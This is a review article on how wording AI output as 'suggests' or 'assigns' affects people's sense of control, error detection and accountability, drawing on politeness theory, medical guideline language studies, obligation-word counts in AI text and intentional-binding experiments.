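# How interface wording about AI suggestions and assignments affects people's sense of control

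## What changes when an interface says "assigns" instead of "suggests"?

Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly brings work to people as well as doing it for them. A hospital system flags a scan, a scheduling system fills a rota, or an accounting system picks out an invoice for someone to check. Designers can present this output with suggestion wording ("suggests", "proposes", "you could"), which treats it as something the person may accept or reject, or with assignment wording ("assigned to you", "your next task is", "you must"), which treats it as a task the person already has. The choice may affect how far people feel in control of their work and how readily they follow the AI. It may also affect how many of the AI's mistakes get through, since the person who receives the output is often the one who is supposed to catch them.

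In an accounts department, for example, an AI system might read the invoices that suppliers email, draft an entry for the books from each one (supplier, amount, account to charge) and pass some of the drafts to an employee. In suggestion wording, her notification might read, "The payables assistant suggests that you review invoice 4417 before payment." In assignment wording, it might read, "The payables assistant has assigned invoice 4417 to you for review before payment." The invoice and the draft are the same in both versions.

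Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes one such product, an AI agent that suggests invoice details and a human "agent supervisor" who can review, confirm or change them, depending on the agent's settings and its confidence in the suggestions. According to Microsoft, the agent also prompts people to act in situations such as when it cannot find a matching vendor or when a business decision needs approval.

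Whether the employee can refuse the review depends on whether the software lets her hand the invoice back and how her manager reacts when she does, not on the notification's wording. She may or may not be able to refuse under either wording, so there are four possible situations.

| | She can refuse the review | She cannot refuse the review |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wording | A choice that reads like a choice | A duty that reads like a choice |
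| Assignment wording | A choice that reads like a duty | A duty that reads like a duty |

Suggestion wording is accurate when the employee can leave invoice 4417 for a colleague and nobody minds. Some workplaces come close to this. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used on the job. The clinicians received suggested diagnoses and flagged anomalies, and overriding these was an ordinary part of their work. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. Assignment wording is just as accurate when reviewing invoice 4417 is the employee's job today and she can't decline it.

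The other two cells are harder. Suppose the notification "suggests" the review, but the manager gets a weekly list of the suggestions each employee passed over and asks about every one. A recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues described something similar. The team started from the AI's recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Although the system's output was a recommendation, Lee and colleagues put it in the role of "manager" because the organisation expected people to follow it and to justify any departure. The director could still refuse, but would have to justify doing so, so the two columns of the table are really the ends of a range.

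Wording a duty as a choice also raises the question of who takes the blame. If the employee accepts the draft under pressure and the payment goes to the wrong supplier, the record shows that the employee agreed to a suggestion. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for arrangements in which workers answer for outcomes that an AI system has partly or wholly decided. Their clearest cases came from banks, where an automated system approved or denied loans and the banker had to face the customer. Those cases didn't involve suggestion wording, but such wording would plausibly make the asymmetry harder to see.

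In the remaining cell, the notification reads "assigned to you" beside a "return to queue" button, and using the button has no consequences. The nearest case in the interviews comes from a crew member at a multinational chain whose AI scheduling system allocated staff to stations. When someone came in to check that the crew was following it, they complied for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred. The fit is imperfect because the crew could refuse in practice but had no formal right to. Ignoring the system also had consequences, at least for other people. A supply chain analyst complained that people who disregard such output disrupt everyone else's work.

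### Three things that one sentence can change

The table varies the wording and the employee's right to refuse. The position the AI appears to hold often changes along with them.

Directive force is how strongly a phrase presses the reader to act, whatever its content. "You must review invoice 4417" has much more of it than "you might want to review invoice 4417". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to users, uses a scoring rule based on this distinction. It has a judge mark an answer as suggestive only if it offers the user an optional recommendation, with phrases such as "might", "consider" or "you could". "You have to" and "X is important" fail the test even if the tone is warm, so the rule separates directive force from friendliness.

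Final say is the person's real right and practical ability to refuse or change what the AI put forward. An employee with a "decline" button and a quota of 200 invoices an hour has the right to refuse but may lack the practical ability. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, makes a similar distinction between material autonomy (genuine authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it) and perceived autonomy (a subjective sense of freedom), and a person can have either without the other.

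An employee may have the final say over one part of a notification and not another. The notification about invoice 4417 contains two things she might want to refuse, the job of reviewing and the draft entry. A company could reasonably require her to do the review and still leave her free to reject the draft. But a reader might not separate the two, and "assigned" might make the draft feel settled when only the job was. Even being free to reject the draft may not give her control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the general point that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI assistant produced does not by itself establish control over the action that follows. This applies to an employee who can only press "accept" or "reject" and cannot correct the account number.

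The role label is the position that an interface or organisation gives the AI, such as tool, employee or supervisor. According to the National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace*, some employers now give AI agents human names, job titles and places on the organisational chart, possibly above the people who work with them. The article advises employers that the employee who deployed the agent remains responsible, whatever the agent's title. Microsoft's product instead gives the title of supervisor to the human. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), some workers strongly resisted an agent that tried to direct or manage people, while others wanted one that would push back and not simply defer to them.

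Lee and colleagues use "manager" to describe the role an AI plays in practice rather than its label, so a product labeled "assistant" can be a manager in their sense.

A small edit can change several things at once. Compare "The payables assistant suggests that you review invoice 4417 if you have time" with "Your AI supervisor has assigned you invoice 4417; complete the review by 5 p.m." The second sentence has more directive force, promotes the AI from assistant to supervisor, and sets a deadline that implies the employee has no right to refuse. Suppose an experimenter gives each sentence to 100 employees, and those who read the second miss more errors in the drafts. The cause could be the commanding verb, deference to a supervisor, a belief that objecting was pointless, or time pressure. The experimenter could not tell which, and many published comparisons have a similar problem.

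Experimenters can separate the effects of directive force, final say and role label by varying each independently. With two levels of each, a complete experiment has eight conditions. Even then, wording affects what people believe about the facts. A user may infer from "assigned" that she cannot refuse, although the interface has a button for refusing. To learn why a wording had its effect, experimenters should therefore also ask participants whether they thought they could refuse.

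People may be able to keep these elements apart when asked about each one. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave distinct answers about how much work an AI agent should do, how closely humans should stay involved, how much leadership the agent should have, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. A notification combines them all in one line, usually sent to someone who is busy.

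### What to measure

Wording could change how people feel, what they do, and how well they judge. These outcomes need separate names because they can change in different directions.

The sense of control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is a person's experience of causing and steering an action and its results. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) defines it as the experience of controlling both one's own body and the external environment. The paper also reports a distinction between the feeling of agency, which is immediate and comes before reflection, and the judgement of agency, which is a person's explicit conclusion about who did something. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people, and the feeling indirectly, for example through how people perceive the timing of events. Neither measure shows who actually made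 the final decision.

Reliance means acting on AI output. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right. Error detection is noticing that a particular output is wrong. A lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean better error detection, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the employee reviews 100 draft entries, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Before the wording changes, she accepts 76 of the correct drafts and 16 of the wrong ones, so she over-relies 16 times and under-relies 4 times. The table compares this with two ways a new wording might change her behaviour.

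| | Correct drafts accepted (of 80) | Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | Drafts rejected | Errors stopped | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 76 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 80 |
| Accepts less | 57 | 12 | 31 | 8 | 65 |
| Detects more | 76 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 88 |

In the "accepts less" row, she stops twice as many errors as before, but only because she has become more suspicious. She is no better at telling good drafts from bad. She could have got the same result by randomly rejecting a quarter of the 92 drafts she used to accept, which would remove 4 of the 16 wrong ones and 19 of the 76 correct ones. The number of errors she stops is therefore not enough to judge whether the new wording is a success.

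In the "detects more" row, she rejects about half as many drafts as in the "accepts less" row but stops more errors, 12 compared with 8. Three quarters of her rejections are justified, compared with half at the outset and only about a quarter in the "accepts less" row. To recognise this result, which a designer would hope for, an experimenter has to record decisions on correct and wrong outputs separately. Signal detection theory provides statistical tools for this.

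More suspicion can still be worthwhile. Compared with the start, the "accepts less" row has 4 fewer wrong payments and 19 more needless rejections. The department comes out ahead if a wrong payment costs more than about five times as much as a needless rejection (19 ÷ 4 = 4.75). That seems likely for a misdirected payment of $50,000, but not for a misfiled box of paper. This is a reason to prefer caution in some jobs, but it isn't evidence that anyone is checking better.

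The arithmetic also assumes that the employee rejects every draft she believes is wrong, which she may be unable to do without the final say. If the software forces her to process every draft unchanged, she will accept all 20 errors, including any she noticed. An experimenter then couldn't tell from her acceptance rate which errors she noticed, and would have to ask her to mark doubtful drafts separately. Assignment wording could produce a milder version of this problem, in which people notice an error but let it pass because they think the matter is already decided.

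### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers were working on how to divide authority between people and machines long before AI agents sent notifications. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, with particular attention to the degree of automation. It is the source of a ten-step scale that most people now cite in the form presented in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

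At level 1 of the 2000 version, the human does everything without help from the computer. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ in whether the human is told afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

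The invoice falls in the middle of the scale, at levels 4 to 6. At each of these levels, the screen could show "Suggested entry: office supplies, $2,380" and the employee could go to lunch without touching it. At level 4, nothing enters the books, because she has to make the entry herself. At level 5, the system waits for her approval. At level 6, the entry may be in the books by the time she gets back. "Suggested" would be accurate at level 4 but rather misleading at level 6, where the system goes ahead unless she objects.

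There is evidence that a machine's share of the work affects people's sense of control, apart from any effect of wording. Limerick and colleagues report a flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which participants had to resolve conflicts with other aircraft. The more of the task the computer took over, the weaker participants' sense of control was on an indirect timing measure. If the level of automation varies along with the verb in a study of wording, researchers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of language.

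Assignment fits the scale less neatly. The ten steps run from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything, but an AI that assigns invoice 4417 makes a decision and leaves the work to the human. The 2000 model can accommodate this because it divides a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. An AI that assigns work is highly automated in selecting the decision and barely automated in carrying it out. The model classifies what the system does but not the words on the screen, so directive force and role label need their own definitions.

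Few experiments directly compare "suggests" with "assigns," though some vary the language of an AI system in other ways. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), for example, found that direct chatbot feedback led to less compliance than polite feedback and more reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom. Much of the remaining evidence comes from studies in which people acted on instructions from other people, read persuasive messages, or worked under automated systems whose wording the researchers did not vary.

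## How binding do "suggest", "should" and "must" sound, and which do AI models write?

Few studies directly compare "suggests" and "assigns", so it helps to start with how sentences in general press people to act. The philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts the things people do by speaking, such as stating, promising and ordering, into five classes. One class, directives, covers a speaker's attempts to get a hearer to do something, including suggestions, requests and orders. A statement that doesn't match the world is false, whereas a directive that doesn't match it just hasn't been carried out, as when the employee never opens invoice 4417 after a notification tells her to review it.

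Directives vary in strength, or directive force. In Searle's example, someone who suggests a trip to the movies and someone who insists on one want the same thing, but the second presses harder. Searle treated the relative position of speaker and hearer as a separate matter. A general who asks a private to clean up the room has probably given an order, while a private who says the same words to the general has made a request or a suggestion. The position doesn't have to be official. An armed robber can order people to raise their hands because he has a gun. Software can have unofficial power too. If an accounting system won't release the day's payments until an employee clears her queue, she has to take its messages seriously whether or not it has official authority over her.

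"Suggest" and "propose" are weak directives, but Searle also counted suggesting that something is true as a weak kind of statement, close to offering a hypothesis. "The assistant suggests that you review invoice 4417" is clearly a mild directive, but "The assistant suggests office supplies" could be a mild directive to use the office supplies account or a tentative claim that it is the right one. An employee who reads it as a claim may be more inclined to ask whether it is true.

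"Recommend" is usually stronger than "suggest" because it conveys some judgement in favour of the action. Both verbs name acts of speaking, whereas "should" and "must" are modal verbs, which linguists call deontic when they express duty or requirement. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such words by the sort of obligation they convey. "Should" commonly expresses advice, sometimes with a moral tone. "Have to" often expresses an obligation that comes from practical constraints, and "need to" one that comes from the demands of a task. "Must" can express a strong obligation, and in writing it often sounds formal or institutional.

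"Assign" differs from the other words. Searle used the term "declarations" for utterances that make something so. For example, "I appoint you chairman" makes the hearer chairman, provided that the speaker holds the right position in the right institution. Searle doesn't discuss "assign", but it seems closely related to "appoint". If the payables assistant has authority over the work queue and assigns invoice 4417 to the employee, the invoice is hers before she has done anything, and she must hand it back to be rid of it. A suggestion would change nothing until she responded.

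"Must" puts pressure on people to act, while "assign" changes who is responsible for a task. "You must review this invoice" applies strong pressure but need not change who is responsible for it. "Assigned to you, no hurry" changes who is responsible with hardly any pressure. Assignment wording includes both kinds, so the results of an experiment that used only one might not apply to the other.

### How politeness softens an order, and when it doesn't

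*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) gives the usual explanation of why people soften directives. It starts from "face", roughly the self-esteem and respect a person stands to lose in front of others. Part of it, negative face, is every competent adult's wish to act without interference. An order threatens negative face because the speaker presumes to steer what the hearer does. On this account, wording a directive as a suggestion reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it. The University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face*, a teaching page on the theory, lists suggestions and advice alongside orders and requests as threats to negative face.

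The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) sets out several ways a speaker can proceed. For the invoice, the bald version is "Review invoice 4417." A version that respects negative face is "Sorry to trouble you, but could you look at invoice 4417?" The speaker can also go off the record with "Invoice 4417 is still waiting," which lets them deny having asked for anything, or say nothing and review the invoice alone.

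Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, connect the two theories by tying the force of a directive to how binding it is on the person addressed. They studied messages from people to ChatGPT, rather than from AI to people. In a sample of 2,000 prompts, users marked politeness less often in 2025 than in 2023. Users lose little by this because a chatbot has no face to threaten, unlike the employee who receives the payables assistant's notifications.

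However, indirect wording loses its softening effect as it becomes conventional. According to the University of Southampton's page, a fully conventional indirect form is "on record" again, meaning that its intent is clear. Hardly anyone hears "Could you look at this?" as a question about ability. "You may want to review this invoice" could likewise come to sound like an instruction if it appears on a screen 40 times a day and always means "review this invoice".

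Power also limits how much a request's wording reveals about whether it can be refused. In a thesis on polite questions, Matsumoto-Gray summarises Brown and Levinson's view that politeness depends on the size of the imposition, the social distance between the parties and their relative power. Hearers take power into account too. If the head of finance writes, "Would you mind glancing at 4417 when you get a chance?", the employee will probably do it promptly. She can tell from the phrasing that her boss is courteous, but very little about whether she can say no.

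Recommendations in medical guidelines may have similarly come to sound binding. *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society* argues, without measuring the effect, that such "recommendations" have become almost imperatives. It says that practitioners feel bound by them however robust the underlying data, and that legal disputes over practitioners' conduct tend to depend on what the guideline said. A recent guideline on hay fever treatments, *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines*, tells readers that its recommendations are not dictates, which suggests that some people treat them that way.

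Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that Brown and Levinson's theory explains how people soften threats to face, which is not the same as politeness, and that analysts shouldn't predict from theory what people will find polite. Researchers working on Chinese and Polish have also disputed whether the theory's idea of face fits those societies. The distinction between softening and politeness matters little for interface wording, where softening is the relevant part. The warning about prediction matters more, because it means someone has to ask readers how binding a phrase sounds to them.

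### What readers make of the words

Medicine has the best evidence on how binding these words sound because guideline authors worry about whether doctors will understand them. An online survey invited people who had registered for a 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and 445 of them, about a third, took part. They read recommendations containing 12 obligation terms and, for each one, moved a slider between 0 (none) and 100 (full) to show how much obligation they thought the guideline authors intended.

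"Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other terms, including "should", fell in between, with wide, overlapping ranges. Respondents agreed much more about "must" than about most of the milder terms. In another survey, 136 German-speaking guideline developers, who write such recommendations themselves, also rated "must" and "must not" as highly binding but were much less consistent about words such as "shall" and "should".

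Strictly, "you may" gives permission and requires nothing, yet the typical respondent placed "may" more than a third of the way up the scale. Perhaps readers assume that a guideline only mentions actions its authors somewhat favour. If so, an AI system that merely mentions an option already pushes people slightly towards it. The survey can't settle this, because respondents judged what authors intended, not how obliged they themselves would feel.

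Guideline writers seldom use "must", the one word readers agree on when judging how binding a recommendation sounds. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evidence-informed language* that "must" could imply a legal duty where none exists. *Flying blind?*, a review of guidelines on monitoring chronic diseases, classed 89 of 103 recommendations from NICE, the English guideline body, as "should", 14 as "consider" and none as "must". Regulators have less reason to avoid the word. According to *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, a study of British veterinary guidelines, the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons said replacing "should" with "must" was the key change that made its code of conduct clearer.

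Another approach is to give the milder words fixed meanings. GRADE, a widely used system for grading medical evidence and recommendations, sorts recommendations into strong and weak. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) reports that a number of organisations write "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a weak one. A panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, as with folate before and during pregnancy, which is cheap and prevents serious birth defects. It makes a weak recommendation when it believes that most would choose the treatment but a substantial number would not, as with chemotherapy for early breast cancer, where some women judge the small gain in survival not worth the side effects.

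In GRADE, the verb expresses how confident the panel is that the benefits outweigh the harms, not how much authority it has over doctors. A reader used to this convention might take "the payables assistant suggests" as a sign of doubt, which has its own effects, when the designer only meant to be polite.

Andrews and colleagues write that, under GRADE, health authorities can turn strong recommendations into measures of the quality of care. They consider weak ones unsuitable for this, unless the measure is whether patients were properly informed and helped to decide for themselves. A manager who queried every suggestion an employee passed over would be breaking this rule. In GRADE, "suggest" comes with a real right to choose otherwise, which it does not in an ordinary software notification.

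Doctors may not notice the difference between strong and weak wording. *"Might" or "suggest"?*, a randomised trial by members of the GRADE group, tested three pairs of phrases for strong and weak recommendations on 341 medical residents in Canada and the United States. The pairs were "we recommend" and "we suggest", "clinicians should" and "clinicians might", and "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". Each resident read one strong and one weak recommendation and chose what to do in a hypothetical case. No pair was clearly better at conveying strength, and most residents who read a strong recommendation chose a course of action that suited a weak one.

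Griebenow and colleagues got a different result for strong recommendations. They surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries about four grades of recommendation, from strongly for a treatment to strongly against it. Given a strong recommendation in favour, 87% said they would treat all eligible patients. When asked how many out of 100 eligible patients they would treat, they gave an average of 88.

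For a weak recommendation in favour, the average answer was 46, with a standard deviation of about 25. Most physicians answered between 30 and 80, so one could treat more than twice as many patients as another after reading the same recommendation. A quarter of respondents felt unable to give a number. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since students and physicians gave broadly similar answers.

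The studies differed in language, country and question, and any of these could explain why they disagree about strong recommendations. Another possible reason is that Griebenow and colleagues asked everyone about all four grades in order, which makes the difference between strong and weak hard to miss, whereas the residents saw only two recommendations. An employee reading a notification is more like the residents, because she sees one verb and not the alternatives the designer rejected.

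Andrews and colleagues accept that readers can misinterpret any wording, and advise panels to add a symbol and make an explanation easy to find. The equivalent for the invoice might be a line under "suggests" saying that the employee can return the review to the queue without giving a reason, though this would help only if the employee really could do so.

### The obligation words that AI models use

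These rankings concern words that people chose. When a language model writes the message, the wording depends on which words the model tends to use. Hart and colleagues counted seven expressions of obligation ("must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "have to", "has to" and "had to") in human and AI texts of the same kinds. These expressions were less common in the AI texts in every comparison.

| Kind of text | AI model | Human text, per 10,000 words | AI text, per 10,000 words |
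|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on news articles | GPT-4o | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Answers to questions | ChatGPT | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Short stories | GPT-4o | 25.7 | 7.6 |
| Short stories, same prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.7 | 9.7 |
| School essays | GPT-4o | 52.9 | 25.3 |
| Personal advice | Eleven models | 47.9 | 13.0 to 23.1 |

The question-and-answer collection contained about 23 million words, while the story and essay comparisons used 150 prompts each. For the stories and essays, Hart and colleagues could compare a human text with an AI text written to the same prompt. Human writers still used obligation words at a higher rate overall, but they had the higher rate in only 55% of the story pairs and 57% of the essay pairs. Many of the remaining pairs were ties, often with no obligation words in either text. Much of the gap came from a minority of human texts that used many obligation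 words.

The pattern is less simple for individual words. These are the average rates for the news narratives and the question-and-answer collection, with percentages calculated from the rounded figures.

| Expression | Human text, per 10,000 words | AI text, per 10,000 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 | 68% lower |
| has to | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% lower |
| had to | 1.4 | 0.3 | 79% lower |
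| should | 6.1 | 4.6 | 25% lower |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 | 20% higher |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 | 36% higher |

Compared with people, the models in these collections underused "have to" much more than "should", but they used "must" more often. "Must" made up about 21% of the obligation words in the AI text and 12% in the human text. Health professionals rated "must" as the most binding word, so AI text isn't necessarily gentler just because it contains fewer obligation words overall. The pattern also depends on the kind of writing. In the school essays, GPT-4o used "need to" only 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 for the students.

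Hart and colleagues think the models have learned the habits of formal, edited prose, which favours "must" and "cannot" over "have to" and "can't". The negative forms fit this explanation well, since the AI text used "can't" less than a fifth as often as the human text but used "cannot" more often. Training that steers models towards a measured tone may also contribute, but the study can't show how much. That would matter to a developer, because tone is easier to adjust than the text a model learned from.

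Word counts are a limited measure of how strongly a text directs its reader. They don't separate duties from guesses, so "must be a witch", from one of the human stories, counts as an obligation. They also include statements that a character "had to" run, which don't direct the reader to do anything. More seriously for advice, they miss plain commands such as "Keep a record of every call and write to your landlord", which contains none of the seven expressions. Hart and colleagues also didn't count "suggest", "consider" or "could", so their results don't show that AI models make more suggestions than people do.

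Length also complicates the advice result, because the models used obligation words at a lower rate than people did but wrote longer replies. The models' replies averaged about 345 words, and the human replies averaged about 124, counting only those of at least 50 words. At the reported rates, a whole reply contained roughly 0.6 obligation words on average, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Hart and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether readers feel less obliged by AI text. Earlier research they cite gives some reason to suspect that readers do, because telling people what they should do increased compliance more than a descriptive version of the same message. But commanding language can also provoke resistance, so using fewer such words could make people more willing to comply.

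The findings also apply only indirectly to the notification about invoice 4417. If the notification comes from a fixed template, a designer chose "assigned to you" and the model's usual wording is irrelevant. That wording matters when the model writes the message itself, but Hart and colleagues had no collection of workplace notifications to analyze.

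## Does carrying out an instruction weaken the feeling of control over one's own action?

When a notification tells an employee to review invoice 4417, she still does the review herself. Psychologists have studied whether people nonetheless feel less in control of an action when someone else chose it. In most of their experiments, participants press a single key and hear a tone a fraction of a second later. This task is very different from accounting work, but it lets researchers control exactly who chose the action and what it caused.

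### Ratings and time judgements

Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how much control they felt or how responsible they were for what happened. These ratings are easy to interpret, but people may give the answer they think they should give.

Researchers often measure the more immediate feeling of agency through intentional binding. When people press a key and cause a tone, they tend to judge the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. Many researchers treat a greater reduction in the perceived gap as a sign of a stronger feeling of control. Some researchers ask people to estimate the gap in milliseconds (ms). Others ask them to watch a fast clock hand and report where it pointed when they pressed the key or heard the tone.

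Barlas and Obhi (2013) used the clock in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, and their averages illustrate the calculation. In one condition, participants pressed any of seven keys and heard a tone 200 ms later. Because people also misjudge the timing of single events, participants separately timed a key press that caused no tone and a tone that followed no key press. The table places the key press at 0 ms and the tone at 200 ms.

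| | Judged time, event on its own | Judged time, press causes tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | −58.2 ms | −11.3 ms | 46.9 ms later |
| Tone | 82.6 ms | 62.3 ms | 20.3 ms earlier |
| Gap between them | 140.8 ms | 73.6 ms | about 67 ms shorter |

The perceived times of the press and the tone moved towards each other by a total of about 67 ms, which is the binding score. This is a small shift. The clock hand took 2.5 seconds to go round 60 positions, so 67 ms is less than two positions.

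### When someone else picks the action

Barlas and Obhi tested whether binding depends on how much choice people have. Participants had one, three or seven keys available. They always decided when to press, and every key produced the same tone, so only the number of available keys varied. Among the 23 participants analysed, binding was about 12 ms with one key, 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven.

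The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks. Only the difference between one key and seven was statistically significant, and that test was one-tailed, meaning it checked only for a difference in the predicted direction. With a single permitted key, the perceived time of the tone even shifted slightly away from the press.

Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, found a similar result with up to four keys and also asked participants to rate their control. When the screen specified which key to press, the 22 participants estimated the gap at 432 ms on average and rated their control over the outcome at 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. When they could choose among four keys, the average estimate fell to 407 ms and the rating rose to 3.87.

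Each press made an arrow appear on the screen, and the arrow matched the direction of the key only half the time. A match raised the control rating by 1.6 points, about three times as much as going from one option to four. The extra options had the larger effect on the time estimates, at 25 ms compared with 8 ms for a match. People's considered judgement of control seems to depend heavily on whether they got the result they were aiming for. If this holds for office work, an employee might care less about who picked the invoice than about whether her correction to it goes through.

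The strongest instructions come from research on coercion. In an early study by Emilie Caspar and others, an experimenter ordered participants to press a key that took money from another participant or gave them a painful electric shock. In one experiment, participants estimated the gap between the key press and the tone that followed at 367 ms when they chose freely and 426 ms under orders. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) replaced the experimenter with another participant, who had no special authority. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed. One of the keys also gave the victim a shock and earned the agent €0.05.

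In the first experiment, the agent either decided for herself or followed the commander's spoken orders. The orders lengthened her time estimates and cut her sense of responsibility by more than half. But hearing an order is an extra event, which could have affected the estimates. In every condition of the second experiment, the commander therefore pressed a key that displayed "deliver a shock" or "do not deliver a shock" on the agent's screen, and the agent was sometimes free to ignore the instruction but otherwise had to comply.

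| | Agent's estimate of the gap | Agent's rating of her own responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no order, free choice | 437 ms | 89% |
| Experiment 1: spoken order | 487 ms | 41% |
| Experiment 2: on-screen instruction, optional | 372 ms | 83% |
| Experiment 2: on-screen instruction, binding | 413 ms | 37% |

The second experiment kept the wording the same but changed who made the final decision. Agents who received the blunt command "Deliver a shock" but knew they could ignore it rated their responsibility nearly as high as agents in the first experiment who had received no order. A low rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who has agreed to follow every instruction is arguably less responsible for what she does.

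Caspar and colleagues also tested a condition in which the computer scrambled the commander's choice, so the binding instruction on the screen was random. The agents knew this, but their results were almost the same as when the commander chose (411 ms and 36%). Having to comply seems to have mattered more than carrying out another person's wishes. An instruction from an AI system could presumably have the same effect, whether or not people think the system has wishes.

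When agents were free to disobey, they did so in about a third of trials, and overall their time estimates did not differ between trials where they disobeyed and trials where they obeyed. Ten of the 31 participants lacked the data for this comparison, so it is weak evidence that people can follow an optional instruction without feeling less in control than if they had rejected it. If that is true, it is encouraging for suggestion wording.

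Barlas (2019), in *When robots tell you what to do*, tested instructions from a machine more directly. Participants either chose which key to press or followed an instruction from a human or a humanoid robot. Barlas described the robot as autonomous in some cases and not in others. Binding and control ratings were both higher when participants chose freely than when they followed instructions, and it made little difference whether the human or the robot gave the instructions. Participants who thought the robot looked more human also tended to report more control.

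An earlier experiment by Obhi and Hall, which Limerick and colleagues describe, suggests that when people act together, binding can depend on whether the partner is a human or a computer. Participants pressed keys alongside a hidden partner and then learned who had caused the tone. They showed binding with a human partner, even if the partner had caused the tone, but none with a computer partner, even when they had caused it themselves. Sharing an action isn't the same as receiving an order, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people always respond to machines as they do to other people.

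### When the machine decides and the person carries it out

The flight simulator experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to ordinary work with software. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervise an aircraft and change its heading when another plane blocked its path. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading and the participant entered and engaged it. At the third, the participant only pressed the button, and at the fourth, the computer did all three steps.

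The timing measure mentioned earlier was binding between engaging the command and seeing the result. Both this binding and participants' ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre fell at each step up. The first step is the most relevant to assignment, because both measures fell even though participants did exactly the same manual work as before and only the decision had moved to the computer.

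The last step is harder to interpret because participants no longer pressed anything and had to time the delay from a light and a sound. The effect on time estimates was also absent at the shortest delay, 750 ms. Berberian and colleagues report that the two measures correlated closely within each person, and take this as support for binding as a measure of control. However, any two measures that change steadily with the level of automation will correlate, even if only one reflects a feeling of control.

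A little help from a computer may not weaken people's feeling of control. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and others in which a computer helped people steer a mouse pointer to a target. Mild assistance did not reduce binding, but medium and high levels did, even though the computer was helping people do what they intended.

### Giving instructions to a computer

When the employee clicks "accept" on the draft entry for invoice 4417, she is in turn instructing the software to record it in the accounts. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on giving instructions to a computer. The analysis of the second included 47 participants, who played a game. They pressed a left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a moment later a cartoon ghost moved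 that way and won or lost points. In other rounds they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

The time estimates showed binding between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement, regardless of whether the person or the computer chose the direction. But when asked how much they had caused the ghost to move, people mostly credited themselves if they had chosen the direction and mostly didn't if the computer had.

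Didion and colleagues conclude that people can judge themselves responsible for what a computer does on their instructions without having an immediate feeling of control over it. Because the feeling won't arise unaided, they advise designers to prompt users to reflect if they want users to take responsibility. Caspar and colleagues found much the same in their commanders. When commanders gave binding orders, they rated their responsibility at 82% and 90%, but their time estimates were no shorter than when they watched or gave orders the agent could ignore.

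The finding that the second gap involved no feeling of control at all is less certain than the ratings. That gap began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's action, so there was little reason to expect binding between an action and its result. Didion and colleagues also adjusted the errors for the length of each gap, which tends to centre them near zero. They do have good evidence that the first gap seemed shorter relative to the second.

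### Does binding measure control at all?

More fundamentally, binding may have little to do with control. Researchers originally linked the two because people perceived voluntary key presses as closer in time to their results, and involuntary movements triggered by brain stimulation as further away. But a voluntary press is also an obvious cause of the tone, so binding might only reflect a belief that one event caused the other. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes also produce binding, even without intentional action.

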